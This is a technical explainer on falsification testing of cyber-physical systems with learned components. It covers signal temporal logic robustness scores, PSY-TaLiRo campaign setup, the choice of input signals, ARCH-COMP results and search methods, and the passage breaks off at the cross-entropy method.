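# Falsification testing of cyber-physical systems with learned components: how the search works and how much of a specification it covers

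## What falsification does and how a run is scored

Falsification is a way of testing cyber-physical systems, which are physical processes together with the software that controls them, such as a car's transmission and its gear controller or a fighter jet and its autopilot. Engineers simulate the system many times and look for an input that makes it break a requirement. They write the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing how signals behave over time. A program then gives each run a number called its robustness, the margin by which the run met or broke the requirement. An optimiser chooses the next inputs to lower this number. If it falls below zero, the input has broken the requirement in simulation, and engineers can replay it to find out why.

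Many such systems now contain a learned component, trained from data instead of programmed by hand, such as a neural network controller or a classifier that reads camera images. Falsification applies to these systems too, because in principle it only requires running the system and observing its output.

### The system as a function

In *Efficient Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Multiple Conjunctive Requirements*, Mathesen, Pedrielli and Fainekos write a system as a function M(x₀, p, u). The initial conditions, such as an aircraft's position and tilt, are x₀. The parameters that stay fixed during a run are p, and the input signals that vary over time, such as throttle and brake, are u. The function returns an output signal, which is a record over time of the quantities in the requirement. In this black-box view, the tester chooses the inputs and observes the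 output without using any knowledge of the equations that connect them.

In *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011) state two conditions that make the view workable. The system must be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. A finite list of numbers must also be enough to describe each input signal, for example the throttle's value at a few fixed times plus a rule for filling in the rest. An input is then a point x in a finite-dimensional space that a search can explore.

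Abbas and colleagues use an automatic transmission as their running example. The car starts at rest, the throttle may take any value from 0 to 100 at each moment of a 30-second run, and the outputs are engine speed and vehicle speed. The model is small, with 69 blocks, two continuous state variables, some look-up tables and a chart with two state machines running in parallel, but they judged that the formal analysis tools of 2011 could not handle it.

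Falsification tests a system by simulation because proving that it meets its requirement is not always possible. For hybrid automata, the standard mathematical model of systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, the problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can always determine in finite time whether an arbitrary system of this kind ever enters a set of bad states. Proof tools exist for narrower classes, including some systems with neural-network controllers, but they need a mathematical description of the system in a form they can handle. Simulation needs only a model that runs, but it can be slow. Mathesen and colleagues say that a single simulation takes minutes to hours for many practical models. A test campaign therefore has a simulation budget, a cap on the number of runs, and the main challenge is choosing those runs well.

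### Writing the requirement down

The usual language for requirements is signal temporal logic, or STL. Its smallest statements are predicates, which compare some function of the signal with a constant: "vehicle speed is below 120". *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) builds everything else from three operators:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | φ U[a,b] ψ

A formula is a predicate p, the negation of a formula, or two formulas joined by "and" or "until". The formula φ U[a,b] ψ holds if ψ is true at some moment between a and b time units from now and φ holds up to that moment.

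The remaining operators are abbreviations. "Or" (∨) is built from "not" and "and". "Eventually", ◇[a,b] φ, means that φ holds at some moment in the interval, and is short for "true until φ". "Always", □[a,b] φ, means that φ holds throughout the interval, and is short for "not eventually not φ". Some papers write F and G instead of ◇ and □.

Intervals are measured from the moment the formula is evaluated, which matters when operators are nested. For example, one benchmark requirement for a column of five cars is □[0,70] ◇[0,30] (y₅ − y₄ ≥ 15). It means that at every moment in the first 70 seconds, the gap between the last two cars must reach at least 15 within the next 30 seconds.

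Some researchers, including Abbas and colleagues, instead use metric temporal logic, an older relative of STL. The two work alike for the thresholds and intervals used here.

### From a verdict to a margin

Evaluating an STL formula on a run gives one of two verdicts, satisfied or violated. That is too little information to guide a search, because all satisfying runs get the same verdict. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) illustrate the problem with a requirement that a signal which drops below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. They show two signals that satisfy it, one comfortably and the other so narrowly that a little noise is enough to make it violate the requirement.

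They remedied this by replacing the verdict with a number. They had introduced the idea in 2006 for finite sequences of time-stamped states, and the 2009 paper extends it to signals in continuous time. In that paper, they wanted to know when samples of a signal, such as the simulated response of an electronic circuit, are enough to establish a property of the continuous signal between the samples. They did not have search in mind as the application.

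*Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) gives the STL version of the rules in full. With ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of formula φ at time t, they are:

| Formula | Reading | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| μ(s) > 0 | predicate | μ(s(t)) |
| ¬φ | not | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | and | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | or | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| □[a,b] φ | always | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
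| ◇[a,b] φ | eventually | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | until | the maximum, over t′ from t+a to t+b, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the minimum of ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t to t′ |

(For continuous signals, read infimum and supremum for minimum and maximum.)

The predicate "speed below 120" becomes 120 − v > 0, where v is the speed, so its robustness is 120 − v. A speed of 113 scores 7, and a speed of 124 scores −4. "Not" flips the sign of the robustness. "And" takes the minimum of the two parts' robustness, because the whole requirement fails if either part fails.

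When a requirement joins its parts with "or", its margin is the largest of the parts' margins, because satisfying one part is enough. Abbas and colleagues tested their transmission against the requirement that either vehicle speed always stays below 120 km/h or engine speed always stays below 4,500 revolutions per minute. A run that peaks at 112 km/h and 4,700 revolutions per minute has margins of 8 and −200. The larger is 8, so the run complies. To violate the requirement, the search has to find a run in which both speeds exceed their limits.

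*Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) treats "always" and "eventually" as "and" and "or" over time, so they need no new scoring rules. For a sampled signal x₀, x₁, ..., x_K, the requirement "x is always above 3" has robustness min(x₀ − 3, x₁ − 3, ..., x_K − 3), the margin at the worst moment. The robustness of "x is eventually above 3" is the margin at the best moment.

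Conditional requirements are scored by the same rules, since "if A then B" means "not A, or B". One transmission benchmark requires that if engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 seconds, then vehicle speed stays below 35 for the first 4 seconds. Suppose the engine peaks at 2,900 and the car reaches 33 in those 4 seconds. Then A has a margin of 100, "not A" has −100, B has 2, and the whole formula scores 2. If the engine had peaked at 3,400, "not A" would have scored 400 and the run would have complied however fast the car went.

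Abbas and colleagues restate Fainekos and Pappas's theorem that if a run has nonzero robustness ε, every signal that stays closer than |ε| to it at every moment gets the same verdict. These signals form a tube around the run. The tube may be narrower than it could be, because Fainekos and Pappas proved that the computed robustness never overstates the true distance to the nearest signal with the opposite verdict, but it can understate that distance.

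In the theorem, a predicate's robustness is a distance in the output space, but STL also allows predicates whose values are not distances. For example, x − 3 > 0 and 10x − 30 > 0 express the same requirement, but the second gives ten times the robustness value on every run. Robustness values can therefore be compared between runs scored with the same formula, but much less reliably between formulas.

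A positive score implies that the run complies and a negative score implies that it does not, but a score of exactly zero is compatible with either. If a car's speed peaks at exactly 120, the requirement "always below 120" fails and "always at most 120" holds, yet both score zero. Tool builders therefore have to pick a convention. Abbas and colleagues search for a robustness below zero, while Mathesen and colleagues also count an input as falsifying when the robustness is exactly zero. The second convention suits requirements with a strict inequality, but a violation reported at exactly zero is worth checking against the run itself.

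Scores very near zero are also doubtful because a simulator only approximates the true solution of the model's equations, and the approximation error can be larger than the score's distance from zero. Abbas and colleagues conclude that a computed score within some band around zero cannot show whether the exact trajectory satisfies the specification, and they concede that the band's width is often unknown.

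### Searching for a negative score

Because each run has a robustness score, falsification can be treated as an optimisation problem. The goal is to find a permitted input x that minimises the robustness of φ at time zero on the run M(x). The optimiser proposes an input, the simulator runs it, a monitor computes the robustness of the output signal, and the optimiser uses the result to choose the next input. This repeats until the score drops below zero or the budget runs out.

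This problem is mathematically hard. The objective can't be written as a formula, because each of its values comes from a simulation, and gradients are normally unavailable. The function is also rarely convex, so a search that only moves downhill can get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one.

Tools can also use the score for more than a pass or fail verdict. Abbas and colleagues let the user set a threshold above zero, so that the search returns runs that only narrowly meet the requirement, or let the search continue past the first violation towards the worst one. They argue that these narrow passes interest designers even when the requirement has already been proved, because they may indicate a design with little safety margin.

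The first tools followed soon after the theory. In 2011, Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues presented *S-TaLiRo*, a Matlab toolbox that searches for runs of minimal robustness in Simulink models, the block diagrams that much of industry uses to design controllers. PSY-TaLiRo is its Python version.

Some later methods replace most of the simulations with a surrogate model, an approximation that is fitted to past runs and takes less compute to run. A violation still counts only if it occurs in the original system. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) describes a method that searches for violations in a learned approximation of the system, then checks each candidate on the original. If the original does not fail, the candidate was spurious, and the method uses it to improve the approximation.

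### A worked example: the levitating magnet

In one benchmark from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify such systems, a neural network holds a magnet in the air above an electromagnet. The input is a reference position Ref, where the magnet should be, and the output is its actual position Pos. In *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*, Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2021) added a requirement named NNx to this benchmark. It was one of three new requirements with several parts, which the organisers used to see whether tools can cope when a requirement can be broken in multiple, possibly competing, ways.

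NNx is a conjunctive specification, a requirement whose parts are joined by "and". Each part is a sub-specification. In the notation above it reads:

◇[0,1](Pos > 3.2) ∧ ◇[1,1.5](□[0,0.5](1.75 < Pos < 2.25)) ∧ □[2,3](1.825 < Pos < 2.175)

The reference stays between 1.95 and 2.05 throughout. The overshoot sub-specification requires the magnet to overshoot its target by rising above 3.2 at some moment in the first second. The settling sub-specification requires the position to stay between 1.75 and 2.25 for some half-second window that starts between 1 and 1.5 seconds. The holding sub-specification requires the position to stay between 1.825 and 2.175 from second 2 to second 3.

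In an invented run, the magnet rises to 3.25 within the first second, then falls, passing 2.40 at 1 second. It sinks steadily to 2.10 at 1.5 seconds and moves between 1.92 and 2.10 until 2 seconds. From then until 3 seconds it stays between 1.94 and 2.075.

For the overshoot, the predicate Pos > 3.2 has the margin Pos − 3.2 at each moment. "Eventually" takes the largest of these margins, which occurs at the peak position of 3.25, so the robustness is 3.25 − 3.2 = 0.05.

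The settling score is computed in two steps because the formula has an "always" inside an "eventually". The band 1.75 < Pos < 2.25 is an "and" of two predicates, so its margin at each moment is the distance to the nearer edge. Under "always", each half-second window scores the margin of its worst moment. The window that starts at 1 second contains the position 2.40, which is 0.15 outside the band, so it scores −0.15. The window that starts at 1.5 seconds contains positions from 1.92 to 2.10. The lowest is 0.17 from the lower edge and the highest is 0.15 from the upper edge, so the window scores 0.15. Every window that starts earlier includes a position above 2.10 and scores less. Under "eventually", the best window's score counts, so the robustness of the settling sub-specification is 0.15.

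For the holding part, the position comes within 1.94 − 1.825 = 0.115 of the lower edge and within 2.175 − 2.075 = 0.10 of the upper edge. The "always" operator takes the smallest margin, so this part scores 0.10.

The two "and" signs then take the minimum:

ρ(NNx) = min(0.05, 0.15, 0.10) = 0.05

The run complies, and so does every position signal that always stays less than 0.05 away from it. If another reference signal lowered the peak to 3.17 and changed nothing else, the overshoot score and the combined score would both be −0.03. The search would then have found a violation, even though the magnet settled and held as well as before.

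The minimum also discards information. If the magnet drifts up to 2.10 during the last second instead of 2.075, the holding margin shrinks from 0.10 to 0.075, but the combined score remains 0.05. An optimiser that receives only the combined score therefore has no indication that it has moved closer to breaking the holding sub-specification, an effect known in the literature as masking.

### Finding a violation and failing to find one

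A violation shows that the simulated model can fail the requirement, regardless of how the search found the input. Anyone with the model can check this by running the same input and recomputing the score. The check is worth doing, because when the ARCH-COMP organisers began to check submitted violations independently in 2021, Ernst and colleagues found configuration errors and computational discrepancies among the submissions. Whether the physical device would fail in the same way depends on how faithful the model is.

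A failed search does not prove that the system satisfies its specification. The search has tried hundreds or thousands of inputs out of a practically unlimited number, and the lowest score it found is only an upper bound on the true minimum. If that score is 0.05, the true minimum is at most 0.05 and could be far below zero.

In *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) publish results for the magnet requirement NNx under two sets of rules for the reference signal, with at most 1,500 simulations per search. Under the first set, the tools could shape the signal freely as long as its jumps were at least three seconds apart. Uniform random sampling and the tools ARIsTEO, ForeSee and PSY-TaLiRo found no violations. Under the second set, the signal had to consist of exactly three constant pieces. Part-X, one of the search algorithms in PSY-TaLiRo, found a violation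 in all ten of its searches, after 191 simulations on average, and the organisers' validation confirmed all ten. A signal with three constant pieces is also legal under the first set of rules if its jumps are far enough apart, as they are when the pieces divide the 40-second run evenly, so the searches under those rules appear to have missed existing violations.

Results for the competition's steam condenser, which is controlled by a recurrent neural network (a network that carries a memory of earlier inputs), differ between years. The condenser's pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a 35-second run. In 2026, no violation was reported for any tool under either set of input rules. But for a requirement with the same formula, Ernst and colleagues recorded in 2021 that Breach, a tool that did not take part in 2026, found a violation in 48 of 50 searches by feeding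 the condenser pulses of varying period and delay.

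## Setting up a campaign in S-TaLiRo or PSY-TaLiRo

In every campaign, the tester supplies the system, the range of inputs it may receive and the requirement before the search begins. A mistake in any of these limits what even a very good optimiser can find. In 2021, Breach found a violation of the steam condenser's requirement because its users had let it try pulses as inputs.

S-TaLiRo and its Python successor PSY-TaLiRo both run the loop of optimiser, simulator and monitor described earlier. The optimiser generates a list of numbers, which the tool splits into fixed values, such as initial conditions, and values from which it builds the input signals. The simulator then returns a trace, which is a timed record of the system's states. The monitor scores the trace by evaluating a temporal logic formula on it.

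The optimiser treats everything between the list of numbers and the score as one function that returns a single number. It needs nothing else, so a tester can switch to another optimiser without changing the model or the requirement.

### The parts of PSY-TaLiRo

*PSY-TaLiRo* (Thibeault, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) explains the reasons for a second toolbox. Many early benchmarks were Simulink models, so S-TaLiRo and several similar tools were written for Matlab. However, robotics researchers increasingly wrote their prototypes in Python, and calls between the two languages take extra time and cause incompatibilities. S-TaLiRo is still in use. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists two tools in that year's competition, ARIsTEO and ATheNA, that rely on it.

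PSY-TaLiRo offers two main ways to describe a system. For a black-box model, the user writes a function that receives the fixed inputs and the value of each signal at evenly spaced times, by default 0.1 time units apart. The function must return a trace, but it can produce it in any way, such as by calling Simulink, starting another program or operating real hardware. Thibeault and colleagues connected the toolbox to PX4, an autopilot for small aircraft such as quadrotors, and tested whether a simulated drone kept out of exclusion zones during a mission. They advise Simulink users not to start a new Matlab session for every simulation, because this is very slow, and to catch errors in the function, because a single unhandled error ends the whole test.

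Users can instead choose an ODE model if they can write the system as ordinary differential equations. They supply a function that computes the rates of change, and a SciPy routine named in PSY-TaLiRo's *Models* integrates those rates.

External monitors score the traces. The main one, RTAMT, has a discrete-time form, which requires a constant time step between samples, and a dense-time form, which does not. Another monitor, Banquo, lets users define their own temporal operators. Users can also replace the monitor with any function that turns a trace into a number, but that number is a robustness value only if the function follows the rules for robustness.

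The toolbox includes two optimisers, uniform random sampling and dual annealing, and accepts others, such as Part-X, through the same interface.

The documentation now covers version 2.1.0, whose interface differs from the one older scripts use. The example on the package page, PSY-TaLiRo's *Ψ-TaLiRo*, accompanies release 1.0.0. It passes three separate arguments to a black-box function and stores the settings in an `Options` object. Current scripts pass one `inputs` object and use `TestOptions`, and several settings have new names. The default settings in PSY-TaLiRo's *Options* allow one search of 400 simulations.

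### From a model to a list of runs

The first script in PSY-TaLiRo's *Examples* tests a small model of an aircraft in flight. The model has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, and its function returns their rates of change at time t:

x₁′ = x₁ − x₂ + 0.1t

x₂′ = x₂ cos(2πx₁) + 0.1t

At time 0, with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.5, the rates are 1 and 0.5. A line above the function marks it as an ODE model and selects RK45, a standard integration method that uses these rates to move the state forward in small steps.

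The requirement is that the state never enters a small square. With a for x₁ and b for x₂, it reads:

□ ¬(−1.6 ≤ a ≤ −1.4 ∧ −1.1 ≤ b ≤ −0.9)

The script passes this formula to RTAMT as text, with a mapping that assigns a to the first column of the trace and b to the second. By the scoring rules for "not" and "and", the margin at each moment is the largest of four numbers: −1.6 − a, a + 1.4, −1.1 − b and b + 0.9. For example, the state (−1.45, −0.5) lies directly above the square, 0.4 from its top edge, and has a margin of 0.4. "Always" makes the run's score the smallest margin along the whole path. The lowest possible score is −0.1, which a run gets if it reaches the centre of the square.

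The options then specify that both variables may start anywhere between −1 and 1, a simulation lasts two time units, and the optimiser may run 100 simulations. The example has no time-varying inputs, so the search has only two dimensions. Every permitted starting point is at least 0.4 to the right of the square, so a violation can occur only if the state enters the square. The formula has no time bounds, so "always" here means throughout the two simulated time units, and the test gives no information about what happens later.

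The script uses uniform random sampling, which draws starting points evenly from the permitted range without using the scores. It passes the model, the specification, the optimiser and the options to `staliro.test`, which returns a list of runs. In PSY-TaLiRo, a "run" is one complete search, not one simulation. The script runs one search, so the list has one entry, containing 100 evaluations. Each evaluation contains the starting point, its score (called the cost in the toolbox) and the trace.

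Finally, the script selects the evaluation with the lowest robustness and plots its path together with the square. If the robustness is negative, the path enters the square and its starting point is a counterexample.

Two settings affect how a tester should read such a list. According to PSY-TaLiRo's *Quickstart*, both built-in optimisers use the whole budget by default, even after finding a violation, because they search for the lowest score. A tester who wants only one violation can set them to stop at the first. The example also leaves out the seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random draws, so a second execution will try 100 different starting points.

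### Turning a signal into a list of numbers

The aircraft example varies only the starting state. For an input that changes over time, such as a throttle, the optimiser sets the signal's value at a few moments ("control points" in PSY-TaLiRo's *Signals*), and an interpolation rule determines its values at other times.

Suppose a throttle signal has seven control points, one every five seconds from 0 to 30, and each can take a value from 0 to 100. The optimiser sets the throttle to 100 at second 10 and 0 at second 15. With piecewise-constant interpolation, the throttle stays at 100 until second 15, then drops immediately to 0. With linear interpolation, it falls steadily between the two points and passes 50 at second 12.5. PSY-TaLiRo's default, pchip, joins the control points with a smooth piecewise-cubic curve that doesn't overshoot them.

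Each control point has its own range, so a tester can set the ranges to reflect what is known about the inputs. In one documented example, the brake may take any value from 0 to 255 at the start but must be at least 128 at 4 seconds.

Each control point adds one dimension to the search. Two signals with seven control points each give a 14-dimensional search, and two initial conditions would raise it to 16. Signals can have different numbers of control points. PSY-TaLiRo's transmission example uses seven for the throttle and three for the brake, for ten dimensions.

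More control points allow more varied signals, but the search space grows quickly. In 14 dimensions, trying every combination of the control points' lowest and highest values would take 2¹⁴ = 16,384 simulations, over ten times the 1,500 that ARCH-COMP allows per search. The times of the control points are normally fixed, but PSY-TaLiRo has an experimental option that lets the optimiser vary them, which adds dimensions.

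### How much the signal's shape matters

Ramezani, Donzé and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this choice in *On Input Generators for Cyber-Physical Systems Falsification*. They tested 44 benchmark requirements with piecewise signals, sine waves and pulses. A pulse is a square wave described by five numbers: its period, width, delay, high value and low value. The researchers let the search vary one, three or five numbers per input signal and held the others fixed. They combined each kind of signal with four search methods, repeated every search five times and allowed 1,000 simulations per search.

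One number per signal was often enough to break a requirement. Pulses of varying width broke 33 of the 44 requirements in all five repeats with every search method, and constant signals broke between 28 and 30 at least once. With more numbers, the searches could find further failures. Linear interpolation broke between 32 and 37 requirements with three numbers, depending on the search method, and between 36 and 43 with five. The only combination that broke all 44 at least once was pulses with five numbers and TuRBO, a search method that fits surrogate models to past simulations. But it succeeded in 209 of 220 searches, slightly fewer than the 214 for TuRBO and pulses with three numbers.

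Results differ widely between requirements, which the totals do not show. The table gives the falsification rate (the share of the five TuRBO searches that found a violation) for three requirements that Ramezani and colleagues singled out as hard.

| Signal and numbers per input | Steam condenser pressure | Gear sequence in a transmission | Gap between the last two of five cars |
|---|---|---|---|
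| Pulse, 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Pulse, 3 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Pulse, 5 | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Piecewise constant, 3 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Piecewise constant, 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Piecewise linear, 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Piecewise linear, 5 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

No single kind of signal works for the condenser, the transmission and the cars at every setting. When the group began this line of work, the only known way to break the condenser's requirement was an input that switches back and forth between its extreme values, which piecewise signals with at most five numbers can hardly approximate. The transmission fails only if the gear input follows a particular sequence with the right timing, and pulses could produce this only when the search controlled all five of their numbers. For the cars, pulses worked less well when the search varied more numbers. TuRBO needed 47 simulations on average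 when it varied only the pulse width, but 457 when it varied all five numbers, and two of the five searches with all five numbers failed.

The result also depends on which parameter the search varies. Pulses of varying width never violated the condenser's requirement, but the same group found a violation in an earlier study by varying only the period.

Ramezani and colleagues tested whether the signals with the greatest coverage are the best choice. They divided the space of times and signal values into cells and counted how many cells a set of random signals passed through. Sine waves covered the most, both on this measure and on a similar one for frequencies, but they found violations less efficiently than the other signals. The researchers suspect that sine waves are too regular, because typical failures come from steps and sudden switches.

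Pulses may have a smaller advantage on an unfamiliar system, because the researchers chose which pulse parameters to vary after trying many combinations on benchmarks that largely overlap with those in the final comparison. A tester with a new system has no such results to guide them. The broader finding, that the choice of signal can move the falsification rate from 0% to 100%, does not depend on which signal performed best.

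### The competition's two input rules

ARCH-COMP runs most of its benchmarks under two rules for the inputs. Under the first, called Instance 1, an input signal may have any shape within its range as long as it is piecewise continuous (continuous apart from isolated jumps). Each team picks its own control points and interpolation, but must base the choice on the problem's description, not on knowledge of where the violations are. The organisers prefer settings that a team uses for many benchmarks.

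Instance 2, the fixed format, prescribes the shape of the input signal, usually constant pieces of equal length, and so sets the number of search dimensions for many benchmarks. The magnet's reference signal has three pieces, so the search has three dimensions. The condenser's input has 20 pieces. In the benchmark with five cars, the leading car's throttle and brake have 20 pieces each, for a total of 40 dimensions. The F-16 fighter jet benchmark varies only three initial angles, so the two instances are the same for that benchmark.

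Teams can find fewer violations under the free rule than under the fixed format, even though signals in the fixed format are generally legal under the free rule too. In 2025, PSY-TaLiRo's team ran two search algorithms on a requirement that a transmission stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Neither algorithm found a violation in ten searches under the free rule, but both found one in all ten searches under the fixed format, after 10 and 13 simulations on average.

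The team had used smooth pchip signals under the free rule and piecewise-constant signals under the fixed format. Another tool, ForeSee, used piecewise-constant signals under the free rule and found a violation in all ten searches. Abrupt changes in throttle or brake probably trigger the failure, and the smooth signals had none.

Violations of the magnet's main requirement were easier to find under the free rule, where random sampling needed 39 simulations on average, compared with 277 under the fixed format. The requirement is that the magnet must settle near its reference position within a few seconds after it strays. Settling is probably harder when the reference keeps moving, and the fixed format allows only two jumps in 40 seconds.

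A result under the free rule therefore depends on both the search algorithm and the team's choice of signal. The fixed format removes most of that choice, which makes it better for comparing algorithms, but it misses any failure that needs a different kind of signal. It makes sense to run both when the goal is to find faults rather than rank tools.

### Set-up errors that limit a campaign

Some errors make a violation impossible to find, and others produce violations that aren't real. More simulations will not fix either kind.

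**Inputs that cannot produce the failure.** If none of the signals being searched can cause a violation, the lowest score stays above zero in every repeat, however long the search runs. The zeros for the condenser in the table above are a clear example. A system that meets its requirement gives the same result. Changing the optimiser does not help, because all optimisers search the same set of signals. The tester has to change that set by adding control points, using another interpolation rule or widening a range that is narrower than the real input. A new violation after such a change shows that the earlier inputs were too restricted, but if none appears, the inputs may still be too restricted or the system may meet its requirement.

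If a trace is sampled too coarsely for the formula's time bounds, a run can pass without the requirement being tested. One requirement for an engine's fuel controller applies whenever the throttle angle rises sharply, which the formula defines as an angle below 8.8 degrees now and above 40 degrees at some moment in the next 0.05 seconds. If the trace has a sample every 0.1 seconds and the monitor checks only the samples, the 0.05-second window contains only the current sample. The angle can't be below 8.8 and above 40 degrees in the same sample, so the monitor never registers a rise and every run passes. ARCH-COMP prescribes a step of 0.01 seconds for this model.

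Coarse sampling can hide real violations and create false ones. If a car's speed briefly exceeds 120 between two samples, the monitor will wrongly pass the requirement "always below 120" and wrongly fail "eventually above 120". In the competition, FalCAuN, which learns a simplified model of the system from observations taken 0.5 to 5 time units apart, reported some violations that the organisers' validation could not confirm. Khandait and colleagues attribute this partly to behaviour between the observed points.

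To check for this error, the tester can simulate the same input with a smaller output step and recompute the score. If the verdict changes, the original step was too large. In PSY-TaLiRo, the step setting of a black-box model controls how often the function receives input values, but the function determines how often it records the output, so the tester needs to check both. A dense-time monitor accepts samples at irregular times, but it cannot recover a peak that the simulator didn't record.

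**A horizon shorter than the formula needs.** The necessary length of a simulation follows from the formula. For nested operators, the tester adds up the upper ends of their intervals, and where "and" or "or" joins two parts, the longer part counts. The requirement on the gap between the last two cars is:

□[0,65] ◇[0,30] □[0,5] (y₅ − y₄ ≥ 8)

The requirement for the cars needs 65 + 30 + 5 = 100 seconds of simulation, which is exactly how long the competition simulates them. For the fuel controller, the simulation can be shorter than the requirement needs. The requirement checks for sharp changes in the throttle until second 50, and after each one it restricts the air-fuel error for up to 5 more seconds. It therefore needs 55 seconds, but the minimum simulation time in the competition's 2025 list is 51. In a 51-second simulation, a throttle change at second 49 leaves only two seconds of data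 to check.

If the monitor scores only the part of an interval that the trace covers, the direction of the error depends on the operator. "Always" takes a minimum, so leaving out moments can raise its score but not lower it, which may hide a violation, while "eventually" takes a maximum, so leaving out moments can lower its score but not raise it, which may create a false violation. The tester can catch the problem before the search starts by comparing the trace's last time stamp with the sum from the formula. If a violation depends on the last few seconds of a trace, the tester should repeat the test in a longer simulation.

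**The formula or model may differ from the intended one.** PSY-TaLiRo's transmission example resembles a competition requirement that limits vehicle speed to below 35 if engine speed stays below 3,000. But the example's formula reverses both comparisons, requiring a vehicle speed of at least 35 if engine speed stays at or above 3,000. The monitor computes a score for either version and gives no warning. Swapping two columns in the mapping from names to trace columns is just as easy to overlook.

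The opening example in PSY-TaLiRo's documentation, *Welcome to Ψ-TaLiRo*, has a fault in its model. The example simulates a thermostat that should keep the temperature between 18 and 22. The heater turns on below 19, but the line that should turn it off above 21 checks for the wrong mode, so it has no effect. The temperature therefore climbs past 30 from every permitted starting point, and the first simulation violates the requirement. When every input fails like this, the tester should suspect the set-up before the design. Scoring a few hand-made traces with known verdicts will catch a reversed comparison or a swapped column, and plotting one ordinary simulation will reveal a heater that never turns off.

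## Choosing a search method

Once the set-up has fixed which failures a campaign can find, the search method determines how many simulations it takes to find them. Methods differ mainly in how much they use the scores from earlier simulations. Uniform random sampling does not use them, simulated annealing compares each new score with one earlier score, and Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all of them. Using earlier scores takes computing time between simulations, and is worthwhile only if the scores at tried inputs help predict the scores at untried inputs.

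### Uniform random sampling

If a fraction p of the permitted inputs violates the requirement, uniform random sampling, the method in the aircraft example, finds at least one violation in N simulations with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 1,500 simulations, this is about 78% if one input in 1,000 violates the requirement, but only 14% if one in 10,000 does. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, so extra control points matter only if they change p. Each draw requires one simulation and almost no other computation, and all the simulations can run in parallel.

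Random sampling also gives an estimate of how rare violations are. In the 2025 competition, Khandait and colleagues report that under the fixed input format, random sampling needed 19 simulations on average to find a signal that pushed a transmission's engine speed above 4,750 within 10 seconds, which implies that roughly 5% of the permitted signals do so. For the requirement that vehicle speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds, ten random searches of 1,500 simulations each found no violations. If 0.02% of the signals violated it, 15,000 draws would have had only a 5% chance of missing them all, so the fraction is probably smaller. It is not zero, because another tool, FReaK, found a violation in each of its ten searches.

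Many benchmark failures occur when inputs are at the ends of their ranges. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* (Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues, 2025) includes a simple variant of random sampling that alternates between random points and corners of the search space, where every input value is at its minimum or maximum. It found a violation of one transmission requirement with a 40-dimensional input after three simulations on average. Like random sampling, the variant doesn't use earlier results to choose new points, so it does no better when violations are rare and away from the corners.

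### Simulated annealing

Simulated annealing keeps one current input x and proposes a new one, x′. If x′ has a lower or equal score, the search moves to x′. If its score is higher by Δ, the search still moves there with probability e^(−βΔ), where β is positive and a larger β makes the search less likely to accept a worse score. With β = 0.5, it accepts a rise from 8 to 10 with probability e^(−1), or 37%. With β = 2, the probability is under 2%. Accepting some worse inputs lets the search escape a local minimum.

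Abbas and colleagues propose inputs using a scheme called hit-and-run, which keeps every proposal within the permitted range. It draws a random direction, finds how far the search can go from x both ways along it before leaving that range, and picks a point between those two limits, usually close to x.

In textbook annealing, β rises on a fixed schedule, so the search becomes less likely to accept a worse score over time. Abbas and colleagues instead adjust β during the search to keep the numbers of accepted and rejected proposals about equal. The adjustment matters because an equivalent formula can give scores ten times larger. The rise of 2 would then be 20, and with β = 0.5 the search would almost always reject it.

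For a fixed β, the search provably visits inputs eventually in proportion to e^(−β × score), so low-scoring inputs come up most often. This guarantee is of little practical use because it typically requires far more steps than any simulation budget allows.

One set of experiments compared annealing with random sampling over 100 searches of up to 1,000 simulations each. One of the systems tested was a third-order delta-sigma modulator, which converts analogue signals to digital ones. Its three internal states must stay between −1 and 1. The score helped annealing more as violations became rarer. With inputs between −0.45 and 0.45, annealing found a violation in 84 searches and random sampling in 81. With the range cut to ±0.40, the counts were 58 and 40, and with ±0.35 they were 21 and 1.

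The transmission results follow the same pattern. One requirement was that either vehicle speed stays below 120 or engine speed stays below 4,500. Random sampling found a violation in all 100 searches, taking 3 seconds on average, while annealing took 11 seconds and failed three times. On a harder requirement, annealing found a violation in 51 searches and random sampling in none.

Annealing usually fails by getting stuck in a local minimum, and Abbas and colleagues suspect this is why it lost on easy problems. Restarting from random inputs would help, but they did not use restarts in the comparison. Researchers still use annealing as a standard method. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes experiments that run it through PSY-TaLiRo on models of a bicycle, a kite, a quadcopter and an F-16. In these experiments, 300 simulations without a new lowest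 score are treated as a sign of a local minimum. A tester could also use this criterion to decide when to restart.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method learns a probability distribution over inputs instead of following a single point. It draws a batch of inputs from the current distribution, simulates the system on each one, and shifts the distribution towards the fraction with the lowest scores before drawing the next batch.

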